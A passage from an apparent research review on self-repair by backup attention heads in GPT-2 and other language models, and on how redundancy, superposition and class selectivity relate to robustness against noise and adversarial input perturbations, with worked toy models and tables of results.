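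A dormant backup can be even harder to find than an OR pair. It writes little in the clean run, so denoising it restores little. One documented backup, head 6 in layer 10 (counting from zero), contributes 0.07 in the intact network and 0.21 once the primary name movers are removed. Copying its clean activation would supply only the smaller contribution, so the experimenter has to remove the primary heads first to see the larger one.

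### Measuring a head twice

Conditional co-ablation measures each head's importance with the primary heads present and again with them removed. The experimenter supplies the primary set *S*. For every other head *u*, the score is

score(*u*) = *E*(effect of ablating *u* after *S*) − *E*(effect of ablating *u* alone)

where *E* measures how much an ablation changes the model's predictions. If *vᵢ* is the change in the logit of word *i* and *pᵢ* is that word's probability in the intact model, then *E* is the prompt average of

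Σ *pᵢ*(*vᵢ* − *v̄*)², with *v̄* = Σ *pᵢvᵢ*

Subtracting *v̄* removes any change that all the logits share, because such a change does not affect the probabilities. Weighting by *pᵢ* emphasizes words to which the model assigned high probability. A dormant backup scores high because its effect grows from almost nothing. A head scores zero if it is irrelevant or equally important in both conditions.

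A small example from the paper's proof shows why the first measurement is not enough. Let *q* be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone. Two other heads, *b* and *n*, both have activation 1, and the output is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*

With the primary heads present, the output is 1 whatever the value of *b*, so ablating *b* has no effect and its gradient is zero. The same is true of *n*, which does not appear in the formula. A score that uses only a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network therefore cannot distinguish *b* from *n*. When *q* is 0, the output equals *b*, so ablating *b* lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating *n* still has no effect.

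*Conditional Co-Ablation* tests whether the method can pick out the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small from the 141 heads that are not primary name movers. The ROC-AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head.

| Score | Condition | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact network | 0.665 |
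| Ablation effect | Primary heads removed | 0.758 |
| Gradient | Primary heads removed | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Difference between the two | 0.941 |
| Gradient-based difference | Difference between the two | 0.938 |

The comparison of 0.941 with 0.665 somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the method receives the list of primary heads and the gradient-based score does not. The baselines that score 0.758 and 0.767 are fairer comparisons because they use the same list. In the last row, a gradient-based score that also compares the two conditions does almost as well as the method, so nearly all of the gain comes from that comparison.

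A high ROC-AUC can also hide errors at the top of a ranking when there are only eight heads to find. The method's top eight included only four of the documented backups, and its top twenty included six. Some of the apparent errors may be real backups, though. The paper builds a second reference set from attention patterns, copying behaviour and small direct contributions, without removing any heads. Three of the set's five heads were already documented and two are new, and as a group they partly compensated when the primary heads were removed. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

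Real backups are easier to find than the perfectly dormant head in the proof. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name scored 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the primary name movers scored 0.93. Both rankings use only the intact network. But the first requires the experimenter to know what the missing heads do, and Xu's experiments on Pythia showed that a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its causal role.

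### Checks on the recovered heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tests whether removing any three heads would make the same backups look important. It selects, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best match the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in the overall change to the model's predictions. When these sets replaced the name movers, the score for finding the backups fell to about 0.40, worse than chance. Adding unrelated heads to the true primary set lowered the score gradually, from 0.92 with one extra head to 0.74 with four. The method therefore depends on a reasonably accurate choice of primary heads, although it still scored 0.94 with only one of the three name movers.

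All eight backups lie in the last three of the model's twelve layers, so a method that favoured late heads would also do well. But on heads from those three layers alone, conditional co-ablation still scored 0.909, compared with 0.691 for single ablation. Fixing the layer-normalisation divisors raised the score on the full set of candidates from 0.941 to 0.983, which suggests that rescaling had been adding noise.

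Ranking heads cannot show that the backups do the repair, so the paper also prevents them from responding. After ablating the primary name movers, it fixes the outputs of the documented backups at their values from the intact network. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Fixing the method's own top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, while fixing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The recovered heads therefore carry some of the repair. However, a large drop does not by itself identify backups, since fixing the top eight heads of a gradient-based ranking lowered the logit difference by 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup.

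### Results on eight other models

No other model has a comparable list of documented backups, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* studies induction in eight models from 160 million to 8 billion parameters. Induction here means the ability to continue a random sequence of tokens when it appears a second time. For each model, the paper takes the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and uses each ranking to choose ten more heads. It then ablates all fourteen and divides the damage by the damage from ablating the four primary heads with ten random ones.

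| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation | Gradient-based score | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia 410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
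| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Conditional co-ablation beats random heads in all eight models, but random heads are a weak baseline. It beats each of the other three rankings in five models, and in two of those cases the margin is tiny. Its average score over model families is 6.70, slightly below the gradient-based score's 6.86.

The test also does not isolate backups. Joint damage includes any damage that removing the ten added heads would cause with the primary heads intact, so a ranking can score well by including heads that were already important. The results show that many models have further heads that matter for induction, but are weak evidence that these heads were dormant.

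A more specific experiment in GPT-2 small measures how much each head contributes to repair by removing the primary heads and then holding that head at its output from the intact model. The method's ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven of twelve combinations of primary set and prompt format, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The correlation was about 0.2 when the primary heads were name movers or induction heads, and close to zero when they were duplicate-token heads. The method is much better at recovering the known IOI backups than at predicting repair elsewhere.

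### Joint effects and separate effects

Experimenters can also detect backups by comparing the damage from ablating several components together with the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives these figures for the IOI heads:

| Ablated heads | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Joint effect divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
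| Eight documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Ablating either group alone has no unusual effect, but ablating both does 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate ablations added together. Ablating the primary name movers alone greatly understates their role, since they contribute 2.52 directly but appear to contribute only 0.30. Even with all eleven heads ablated, about half of the original logit difference remains, so the network has other ways to favour the right name.

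The truth table shows the same pattern in its simplest form. In an OR pair, each head has a separate effect of 0 and the joint effect is 1, more than the sum. In an ADDER pair, two separate effects of 1 give a joint effect of 2. An AND pair is sub-additive, because removing either head breaks the behaviour, so the separate effects and the joint effect are all 1. Two heads in series, where one feeds the other, give the same result as an AND pair.

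Conditional co-ablation builds on the same comparison. For a single primary head *s* and a candidate *u*, the effect of ablating *u* after *s* is the joint effect minus the effect of *s*. Subtracting the effect of *u* alone leaves

joint effect − effect of *s* − effect of *u*

which is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not explain. With three primary heads, the candidate can also interact with pairs of them and with all three at once. Measuring the candidate before and after removing the whole set captures all these interactions together, in 283 forward passes for the 141 candidates. A version that measured only the interactions with individual primary heads took 567 passes and scored slightly lower, at 0.927.

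Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) report a sub-additive case in *Wired for Overconfidence*, a study of why language models express high confidence in wrong answers. They asked a model a factual question and then had it rate its confidence from 0 to 99. Their measure was the average logit of a set of high ratings minus the average logit of a set of low ones. To ablate a component, they replaced its activation at the end of the prompt with its activation from a matching prompt that had the right answer in place of the model's wrong one.

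In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, ablating the ten highest-ranked components one at a time had effects that summed to about 20.3, but ablating all ten together had an effect of only 8.5. The whole confidence signal was about 10, so the separate effects could not have been independent contributions to it. Most of these components were MLP blocks in late layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that they work as an interconnected group with shared pathways. Removing the 3,000 most important connections in this model eliminated 79% of the signal, so any backup pathways outside the circuit could preserve only a limited part of it.

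Sub-additivity in a group does not rule out backups within it, because many components in series could mask the effect of a few OR pairs. In Llama 3.2, several early MLP blocks ranked highly but had no effect when ablated alone. Zhao and colleagues interpret them as relays that do not independently drive the behaviour, but components with backups would give the same result. A simpler possible explanation is that these blocks act at other positions in the prompt, since the ablation changed only the last one. Ablating the blocks in pairs, and at every position, would help distinguish these explanations.

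The choice of metric can also create super-additivity. In the earlier example of four heads that each add 1 against a weak push toward "John", removing one head leaves accuracy unchanged, while removing all four eliminates it. Yet each head always adds the same amount to the logit difference, and none is a dormant backup.

### What fine-tuning does to the backups

Further training can turn a backup into a primary component. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on more IOI sentences. After three passes through the data, the average logit difference rose from about 3.6 to 11.6. Heads new to the circuit accounted for about 2.2 of the 11.6, so most of the increase came from heads already in it. One backup, head 10 in layer 10, began to behave like a primary name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

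The negative name movers also grew stronger, although they push the output away from the right answer. Chhabra and colleagues connect this with earlier work suggesting that such heads play a role in self-repair. But stronger negative name movers do not show that the fine-tuned network repairs itself better. Ablating the original groups of heads did more damage after fine-tuning than before, which is hard to interpret because the logit difference was also much larger. The promoted backup makes the effect on redundancy even harder to predict. It adds to the margin that the network can lose before it gives the wrong answer, but it may be less able to compensate when another name mover is removed.

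Chhabra and colleagues trained a model on sentences in which the correct final name had been replaced with an unrelated one. The primary name movers stopped copying the correct name, and the training also damaged the backup and negative name movers. The extra heads offered little protection because the same training signal reached all of them. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanism but, unlike self-repair, this required changing the weights again.

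### A missing head and a misled head

These ablation experiments all remove or weaken heads on ordinary prompts. None changes the input so that the primary name movers copy the wrong name. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues misled the circuit by adding a sentence to the prompt, but they did not establish what the backups contribute when the primary heads are wrong.

The backups may not help, because they seem to respond to missing output. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduces the strength of the primary heads in steps, the backups' output grows steadily, by 4% when the primary heads lose a quarter of their strength and by 15% when they lose all of it. A misled name mover may still write at full strength but with the wrong name, which would leave no missing output for the backups to replace. If the same S-inhibition heads guide the backups, the backups could also copy the wrong name.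 The S-inhibition heads are much less backed up than the name movers, since ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.31 instead of 0.28.

A direct test would use sentences that make the primary name movers favor the wrong name. The experimenter would fix the backups' outputs at their values from a normal sentence and see whether the error grew or shrank. If it grew, the backups had been reducing it, and if it shrank, they had been adding to it.

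## What simple models predict

Small mathematical models can show when spare or spread-out parts should protect a network against a changed input, because the modeller knows every weight and can calculate the worst possible change. In these models, protection depends more on how the input changes and whether different parts fail together than on how concentrated the circuit is.

### One feature or twenty-five

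A simple model computes a score by adding up 25 input features, each multiplied by a weight. On an ordinary input every feature has the value 1, and the answer is right as long as the score is above zero. A concentrated score gives one feature a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, while a spread score gives each feature a weight of 1/25. Both scores equal 1 on the ordinary input.

Suppose one feature used in the score flips from 1 to −1, as a spurious cue might when it stops matching the right answer. The score then falls by twice that feature's weight. The concentrated score drops to 1 − 2 = −1 and gives the wrong answer, while the spread score drops only to 1 − 2/25 = 0.92.

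This comparison assumes that the flip hits a feature the score depends on. If the flip hits one of the 25 features at random, both scores fall by 0.08 on average. The spread score loses 0.08 every time and stays right, whereas the concentrated score loses 2 in one case out of 25 and nothing in the others.

An adversary can change many features at once, within a budget. Let *w* be the list of weights and *δ* the list of changes. The score then changes by *w*·*δ*, the sum of each weight times its feature's change. An L2 budget limits the length of *δ*, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of *w*·*δ* is at most the length of *w* times the length of *δ*. The adversary reaches this limit by changing each feature in proportion to its weight, in the harmful direction.

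The concentrated weights have length 1, and the spread weights have length √(25 × (1/25)²) = 1/5. An attack with an L2 budget of 2 can therefore lower the concentrated score by 2, to −1, and the spread score by 0.4, to 0.6. The best attack on the spread score lowers each of the 25 features by 0.4.

A per-feature (L∞) budget limits the change to each feature separately, so the attacker can change every feature by the full amount. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker lowers every feature by 0.5, and the score falls by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 in both cases, so both scores fall to 0.5.

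| Input change | What determines the fall | Concentrated score | Spread score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relied-on feature flips | Largest weight (1 or 1/25) | −1 | 0.92 |
| L2 budget of 2 | Length of the weights (1 or 1/5) | −1 | 0.6 |
| Per-feature budget of 0.5 | Sum of the weights (1 or 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The effect of random noise, like that of the L2 attack, depends on the length of the weight vector. If each feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the score has a standard deviation equal to that length, so it is five times smaller for the spread score. Much of this advantage disappears if the noise is mildly correlated across features. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of features, the noise in the spread score rises from 0.2 to 0.48, and adding more features could not bring it below 0.45.

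The spread score never does worse than the concentrated one in the table, but only because all the features are equally strong. If the 25 features in the spread score have the value 0.2 instead of 1, their weights must rise to 1/5 to keep the score at 1. The weights then have an L2 norm of 1 and sum to 5. An L2 budget of 2 lowers this score to −1, the same as the concentrated score. A per-feature budget of 0.5 lowers it to −1.5, but lowers a concentrated score that uses one feature of value 1 only to 0.5.

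### Many weak features and one strong one

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification task in which relying on many weak features is accurate but fragile. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals *y* most of the time (for example, with 95% probability) and −*y* otherwise. Each of the *d* weak features equals *ηy* plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

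With 400 weak features and *η* = 0.2, a single weak feature has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging all 400 keeps the mean at 0.2*y* but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√400 = 0.05. The mean is then four standard deviations from zero, so on clean inputs the sign of the average is right about 99.997% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

Suppose an adversary can shift each feature by up to 0.4, which is 2*η*. Shifting every weak feature by this amount toward the wrong label moves its mean from 0.2*y* to −0.2*y*. The mean of their average is then four standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the average is right only about 0.003% of the time. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.6 without changing its sign, so its accuracy stays at 95%.

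The shifts do damage because they are all in the same direction. If each weak feature instead moved up or down by 0.4 at random, the shifts would mostly cancel, and the average would still be right about 99.99% of the time.

The type of budget matters just as much. The coordinated attack has an L2 size of 0.4 × √400 = 8. With an L2 budget of 2, an attacker can flip the strong feature by using the whole budget on it, which makes the concentrated classifier wrong every time. The best attack of the same size on the average lowers it by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The average is then still two standard deviations on the correct side of the decision threshold, and its accuracy is 97.7%. Spreading is also safer if the strong feature is a spurious cue that reverses after training, because the concentrated classifier's accuracy then falls to 5% while the average is unaffected.

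Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust to the per-feature attack on this task. If a classifier's error rate on clean inputs is at most *δ* and the strong feature is right with probability *p*, the classifier's accuracy under attack is at most *δp*/(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is 19%.

The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, where it conflicts with the weak features. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four out of five such conflicts. The attack creates the same kind of conflict on the other 95% of inputs, but there the strong feature is right. Since the classifier follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of conflicts, it gets at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of all inputs right.

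The training objective determines which arrangement a classifier learns. For a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training on this task gives over 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% on attacked inputs. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of *p* on both. In this model, adversarial training therefore makes a classifier more concentrated. This prediction can be compared with the circuits of adversarially trained GPT-2 models.

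Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training by using only well-correlated pixels. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

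Two papers object to generalizing from this task. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that a shift of 2*η* does not produce a proper adversarial example. This objection has some force with 400 weak features, because the shifted features together outweigh the strong one, and someone who knew only the clean data would also assign most shifted inputs to the other class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) accepts that such distributions are possible but argues that standard image datasets differ because their classes are well separated, and concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. These objections don't affect the arithmetic, but they make it less certain how often the same trade-off occurs in real networks.

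### Counting failed heads

The linear models treat a changed input as a shift in a score. Another approach treats each attention head as either working or failing. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) considers a network of *L* layers with *H* heads each, where each head fails with probability *p*. For each of two cases, it gives a simple upper limit on the chance that the network fails.

If the heads in a layer are redundant, the layer works as long as one of them does. If each head fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *H* heads in a layer fail is *p*ᴴ. The chance that at least one of the *L* layers fails is at most the sum of the layers' separate chances, *Lp*ᴴ. If the heads are specialised and the network needs all of them, one failed head is enough to make the network fail, so the upper limit is *LHp*. For two layers, four heads per layer and *p* = 0.1, the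 limits are 2 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0002 and 2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.8. The second limit is rather loose, since with eight specialised heads failing independently, the network would fail 57% of the time.

The advantage of redundancy shrinks when one event can disable every head. If a misleading input does this with probability 0.05, and the heads otherwise fail independently as before, the limit for redundant heads becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × *Lp*ᴴ.

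| Heads per layer | Redundant, independent failures | Redundant, with a common cause | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.069 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.0502 | 0.8 |

With four heads, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause, and adding more heads could never reduce the risk below 0.05. A common cause can also flip the sign of the spread score with 25 features. If 13 of them come from one source and flip together, the score is 12/25 − 13/25 = −0.04, and the answer is wrong even though no single feature has much weight.

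When an experimenter ablates heads at random, choosing each one separately, the failures are independent. A changed input usually causes correlated failures because all heads in a layer read the same residual stream, as Qiao points out when questioning the independence assumption. If the altered input adds an error vector to the stream, each head receives that error multiplied by its own input matrices. A head can avoid the error only if its matrices are largely insensitive to the error's direction. Heads with different functions may well read different directions, but redundant heads rely on the same information, so an error in that information is likely to affect all of them. Heads may also fail together because they are trained on the same data and can learn the same spurious cue.

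Qiao also tested whether extra heads act as spare copies in small transformers with linear attention, a simplified form of attention that stores pairs of items in a matrix and retrieves one item when given the other. With one head, the retrieval error under the simplest storage rule was 0.403. Eight independent copies would have reduced it to 0.403⁸, or about 0.0007, but the measured error with eight heads was 0.246. The total size of the stored matrices explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the error, and dividing the same total among more or fewer heads made little difference.

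Qiao reasonably concludes that extra heads provide storage capacity rather than redundancy. However, the result does not show that redundant heads fail together, because these heads may never have been copies of one another. The models also had at most two layers and lacked the softmax attention of GPT-2, in which several heads can clearly replace one another.

### Superposition and interference

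The linear examples gave every feature its own input. Inside a network, features often have to share space. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. This is superposition. When feature *i* has activation *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ*, with each direction of length 1, the value that a later layer reads for feature *j* is

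*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ*(*vᵢ*·*vⱼ*)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The second term is the interference. It is usually small, because only a few features are active on an ordinary input.

Suppose the target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. If one of them has an activation of 1, the reading is off by 0.1, and the network can learn a threshold that removes such small errors. But an attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading. The calculation is the same as for the weak input features. The target has a weight of 1 in the reading and each of the others has a weight of 0.1, so the weights sum to 11 and have an L2 norm of 1.41. The worst error is therefore 11 times as large as it would be without overlap under a per-feature budget, and 1.41 times as large under an L2 budget.

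A network that computes in superposition can be reliable on average and still be easy to attack. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) makes this point about mathematical constructions of such networks. The reliability results average over sets of active features drawn independently of the directions that represent them, but an adversary can choose features based on those directions.

### Testing the link in both directions

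Gorton and Lewis tested the connection between superposition and attacks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network is trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The final step is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. They controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. When features are rarely active at the same time, interference causes less reconstruction error, so the network represents more of them.

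Gorton and Lewis first trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity, then attacked each one with an L2 budget equal to 10% of the average length of an input and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used for testing, but they argue that this should have made the sparser cases look more robust, because fewer active features leave fewer routes for an attack.

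To test whether training against attacks also changes how networks represent features, researchers trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable than ordinary ones and represented fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

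Two results did not fit a simple relationship between the amount of superposition and vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped sharply at the level of superposition where features form pairs that point in opposite directions, probably because activating one feature in a pair pushes the reading of the other below zero, and the ReLU then removes the error. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of features are easier to exploit than others, even with the same total amount of superposition.

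Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) examined these arrangements directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into a few dimensions, and has to name the class with the most evidence. The researchers could recalculate the correct class after every perturbation, so they could exclude attacks that changed it.

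The Cauchy–Schwarz argument also gives the best L2 attack on this network. To move the answer from class *j* to class *k*, the attacker changes each input in proportion to the overlap between the input's internal direction and the difference *wₖ* − *wⱼ*, where *wₖ* and *wⱼ* are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. An input unrelated to either class can therefore help the attacker if its direction overlaps with that difference. A standard gradient-based search, which did not use this formula, found attacks whose cosine similarities to the predicted ones were 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

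A small example from the paper shows why the arrangement matters. Class 1 is at (1, 0) and class 2 is at (0, 1), so their difference is (−1, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1), its overlap with this difference is zero, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change class 3's input. If class 3 points along (1, −1), the overlap is large and the attack lowers class 3's input. Both networks have three classes in two dimensions, so the number of features per dimension cannot distinguish them.

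When the network had as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any size they tested. They also measured accuracy under attack for different amounts of compression.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
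| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls steadily along each row, but the number of classes also rises, which itself makes the task harder. The number of classes cannot explain most of the fall, because accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. However, the extra dimensions also gave the second network more capacity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the same criticism of the test with as many dimensions as classes. Widening a network adds capacity as well as removing overlap, so it remains unclear whether reducing overlap at a fixed width would make a network more robust without harming its performance.

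Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions were a good predictor of how attacks affected the other classes (a correlation of 0.89). When it had ten, they were a poor one (0.16). The two-dimensional classifier was also much less accurate on clean images, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%. These results show that attacks exploit interference when there is a lot of it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

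Their work on how attacks transfer between networks also bears on common-cause failure. An attack designed for one toy network fooled another only 5% of the time when the training features were independent, because each network had arranged its features differently. When correlations in the data led all the networks to nearly the same arrangement, such attacks succeeded 98% of the time. By the same reasoning, spare components that have learned the same arrangement would offer little protection against an attack on any one of them. However, this experiment compared whole networks, not components.

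### What adversarial training removes

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked why adversarial training had lowered superposition in Gorton and Lewis's toy network. The network could be keeping the same features and arranging them with less overlap, or it could be representing fewer of them. Elimadi found that adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinarily trained networks did at all four levels of sparsity tested.

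Elimadi made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6 and 70 features weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2, to see which ones the networks dropped. At every level of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The ordinary network dropped none at the two sparsest levels. This resembles Tsipras and colleagues' result that adversarial training makes a classifier ignore the weak features and rely on the strong one.

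The experiment's design made this outcome quite likely. By a rough calculation, the attack budget was about 1 or more, while weak features could never exceed 0.2, so the attacker could easily erase or imitate any of them. Elimadi also excluded sparsity levels at which ordinary and adversarial training led to similar numbers of dropped features. The result shows that dropping weak features can reduce superposition, but a smaller difference in feature strength might produce a more gradual pattern.

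Larger networks do not always respond this way. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust image classifiers more accurately than those of ordinary ones, and took this as a sign of less superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead calculated an effective number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's total activation is divided among its features. Adversarial training raised this number by up to 100% on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. The number tended to rise in wide networks and fall in narrow ones.

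Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help defend it, while a network without spare capacity must drop some. Their measure depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and they describe it as a way to compare networks, not a literal count. Even so, their networks became more robust in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness always requires less superposition. None of these experiments changed how many components could do the same job, so they provide little evidence about redundancy itself. Experiments that make a network's units more or less selective come closer to changing concentration directly.

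### Predictions for each type of change

The table lists the more robust arrangement in each model. For superposition, the comparison is between more and fewer features per dimension.

| Model | Input change | More robust arrangement | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 equal features | Random noise | Spread | The errors are independent |
| 25 equal features | One relied-on feature flips | Spread | The other features keep their values |
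| 25 equal features | L2 attack, budget 2 | Spread | Both sets of weights sum to 1 |
| 25 equal features | Per-feature attack, budget 0.5 | No difference | Both sets of weights sum to 1 |
| One strong feature or 400 weak ones | Random shifts of 0.4 | Spread | The shifts are independent |
| One strong feature or 400 weak ones | The strong feature reverses | Spread | The weak features do not reverse with it |
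| One strong feature or 400 weak ones | Per-feature attack, budget 0.4 | Concentrated | The budget is larger than the weak features' mean but smaller than the strong feature's value |
| One strong feature or 400 weak ones | L2 attack, budget 2 | Spread | The attacker can spend the whole budget on the strong feature |
| Redundant or specialised heads | Separate heads fail at random | Redundant | Failures are independent, and one working head per layer is enough |
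| Redundant or specialised heads | A misleading signal reaches every head | No difference | The signal disables all the heads at once |
| Features in superposition | L2 attack | Usually fewer features per dimension | The features do not form opposite pairs, and the network has enough capacity for the task |

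## Experiments that change how concentrated a network is

In the simple models, spreading a function over many features usually protects it against independent noise but can weaken it against an attacker able to shift every feature slightly. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether trained image classifiers show a similar contrast. They controlled how many classes each unit responded to during training, then measured the networks' performance on corrupted and attacked images. Earlier studies had mostly judged the importance of selective units by ablating them one at a time, which measures removal robustness.

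### Class selectivity and how to control it

A unit in these networks is a feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces as it moves across an image. Leavitt and Morcos averaged each grid to get one activation per image, then averaged over the images in each class. If *μ*max is the unit's highest class average and *μ*rest is its average over all the other classes, its selectivity index is

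*SI* = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

The activations are never negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has an index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

To control selectivity, they added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − *α* × mean selectivity

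A positive *α* rewards selective units, and a negative *α* penalises them. The mean is taken over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that deep layers with many units don't dominate it. The mean excludes the final layer, where each unit must favour one class for the network to classify inputs.

Leavitt and Morcos trained three convolutional networks. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each value of *α*, they ran ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 with 20 different random seeds and ResNet-50 with five.

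### Opposite results for corruptions and attacks

The corrupted test images had alterations such as motion blur or changed brightness, each at five levels of severity. ResNet-18 classified 13.5% of them correctly when selectivity was neither penalised nor rewarded, and 17% when it was penalised with *α* = −2. Penalising selectivity improved accuracy on all 15 types of corruption in ResNet-18, 14 of 15 in ResNet-50 and 14 of 19 in ResNet-20. Rewarding selectivity made little difference to ResNet-18's accuracy up to *α* = 1 and lowered it at higher values.

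Penalising selectivity can also raise accuracy on clean images, but the results were similar after Leavitt and Morcos controlled for this. The low scores may partly reflect the choice of test images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) note in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, an earlier version of the study, that the corrupted set uses different photographs from the ordinary Tiny ImageNet test set.

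The adversarial tests used two attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates how the loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this repeatedly in small steps. Under very small perturbations, differences in clean accuracy hid any effect of selectivity. As the perturbations grew, the more selective networks became more accurate than the less selective ones. The two most selective versions of ResNet-20 fit this pattern less well, probably because strong selectivity had already greatly reduced their clean accuracy.

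A network can appear to resist such attacks only because its gradients are uninformative, a problem called gradient masking. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this and concluded that masking could explain at most part of the advantage. Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult natural photographs.

These results fit Tsipras and colleagues' task, where relying on many weak features is safe against random shifts but not against coordinated ones. In that task, spreading reliance across features is also safer under an L2 budget, so L2 attacks would be a useful further test.

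### Why the two results might differ

Leavitt and Morcos first measured each network's Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each pixel. Its norm was larger in the less selective networks, so a small change to the image moved their outputs further. This fits their weakness under attack, but the norm is only a rough guide to robustness, because doubling all of a network's logits would double its Jacobian without changing any of its answers.

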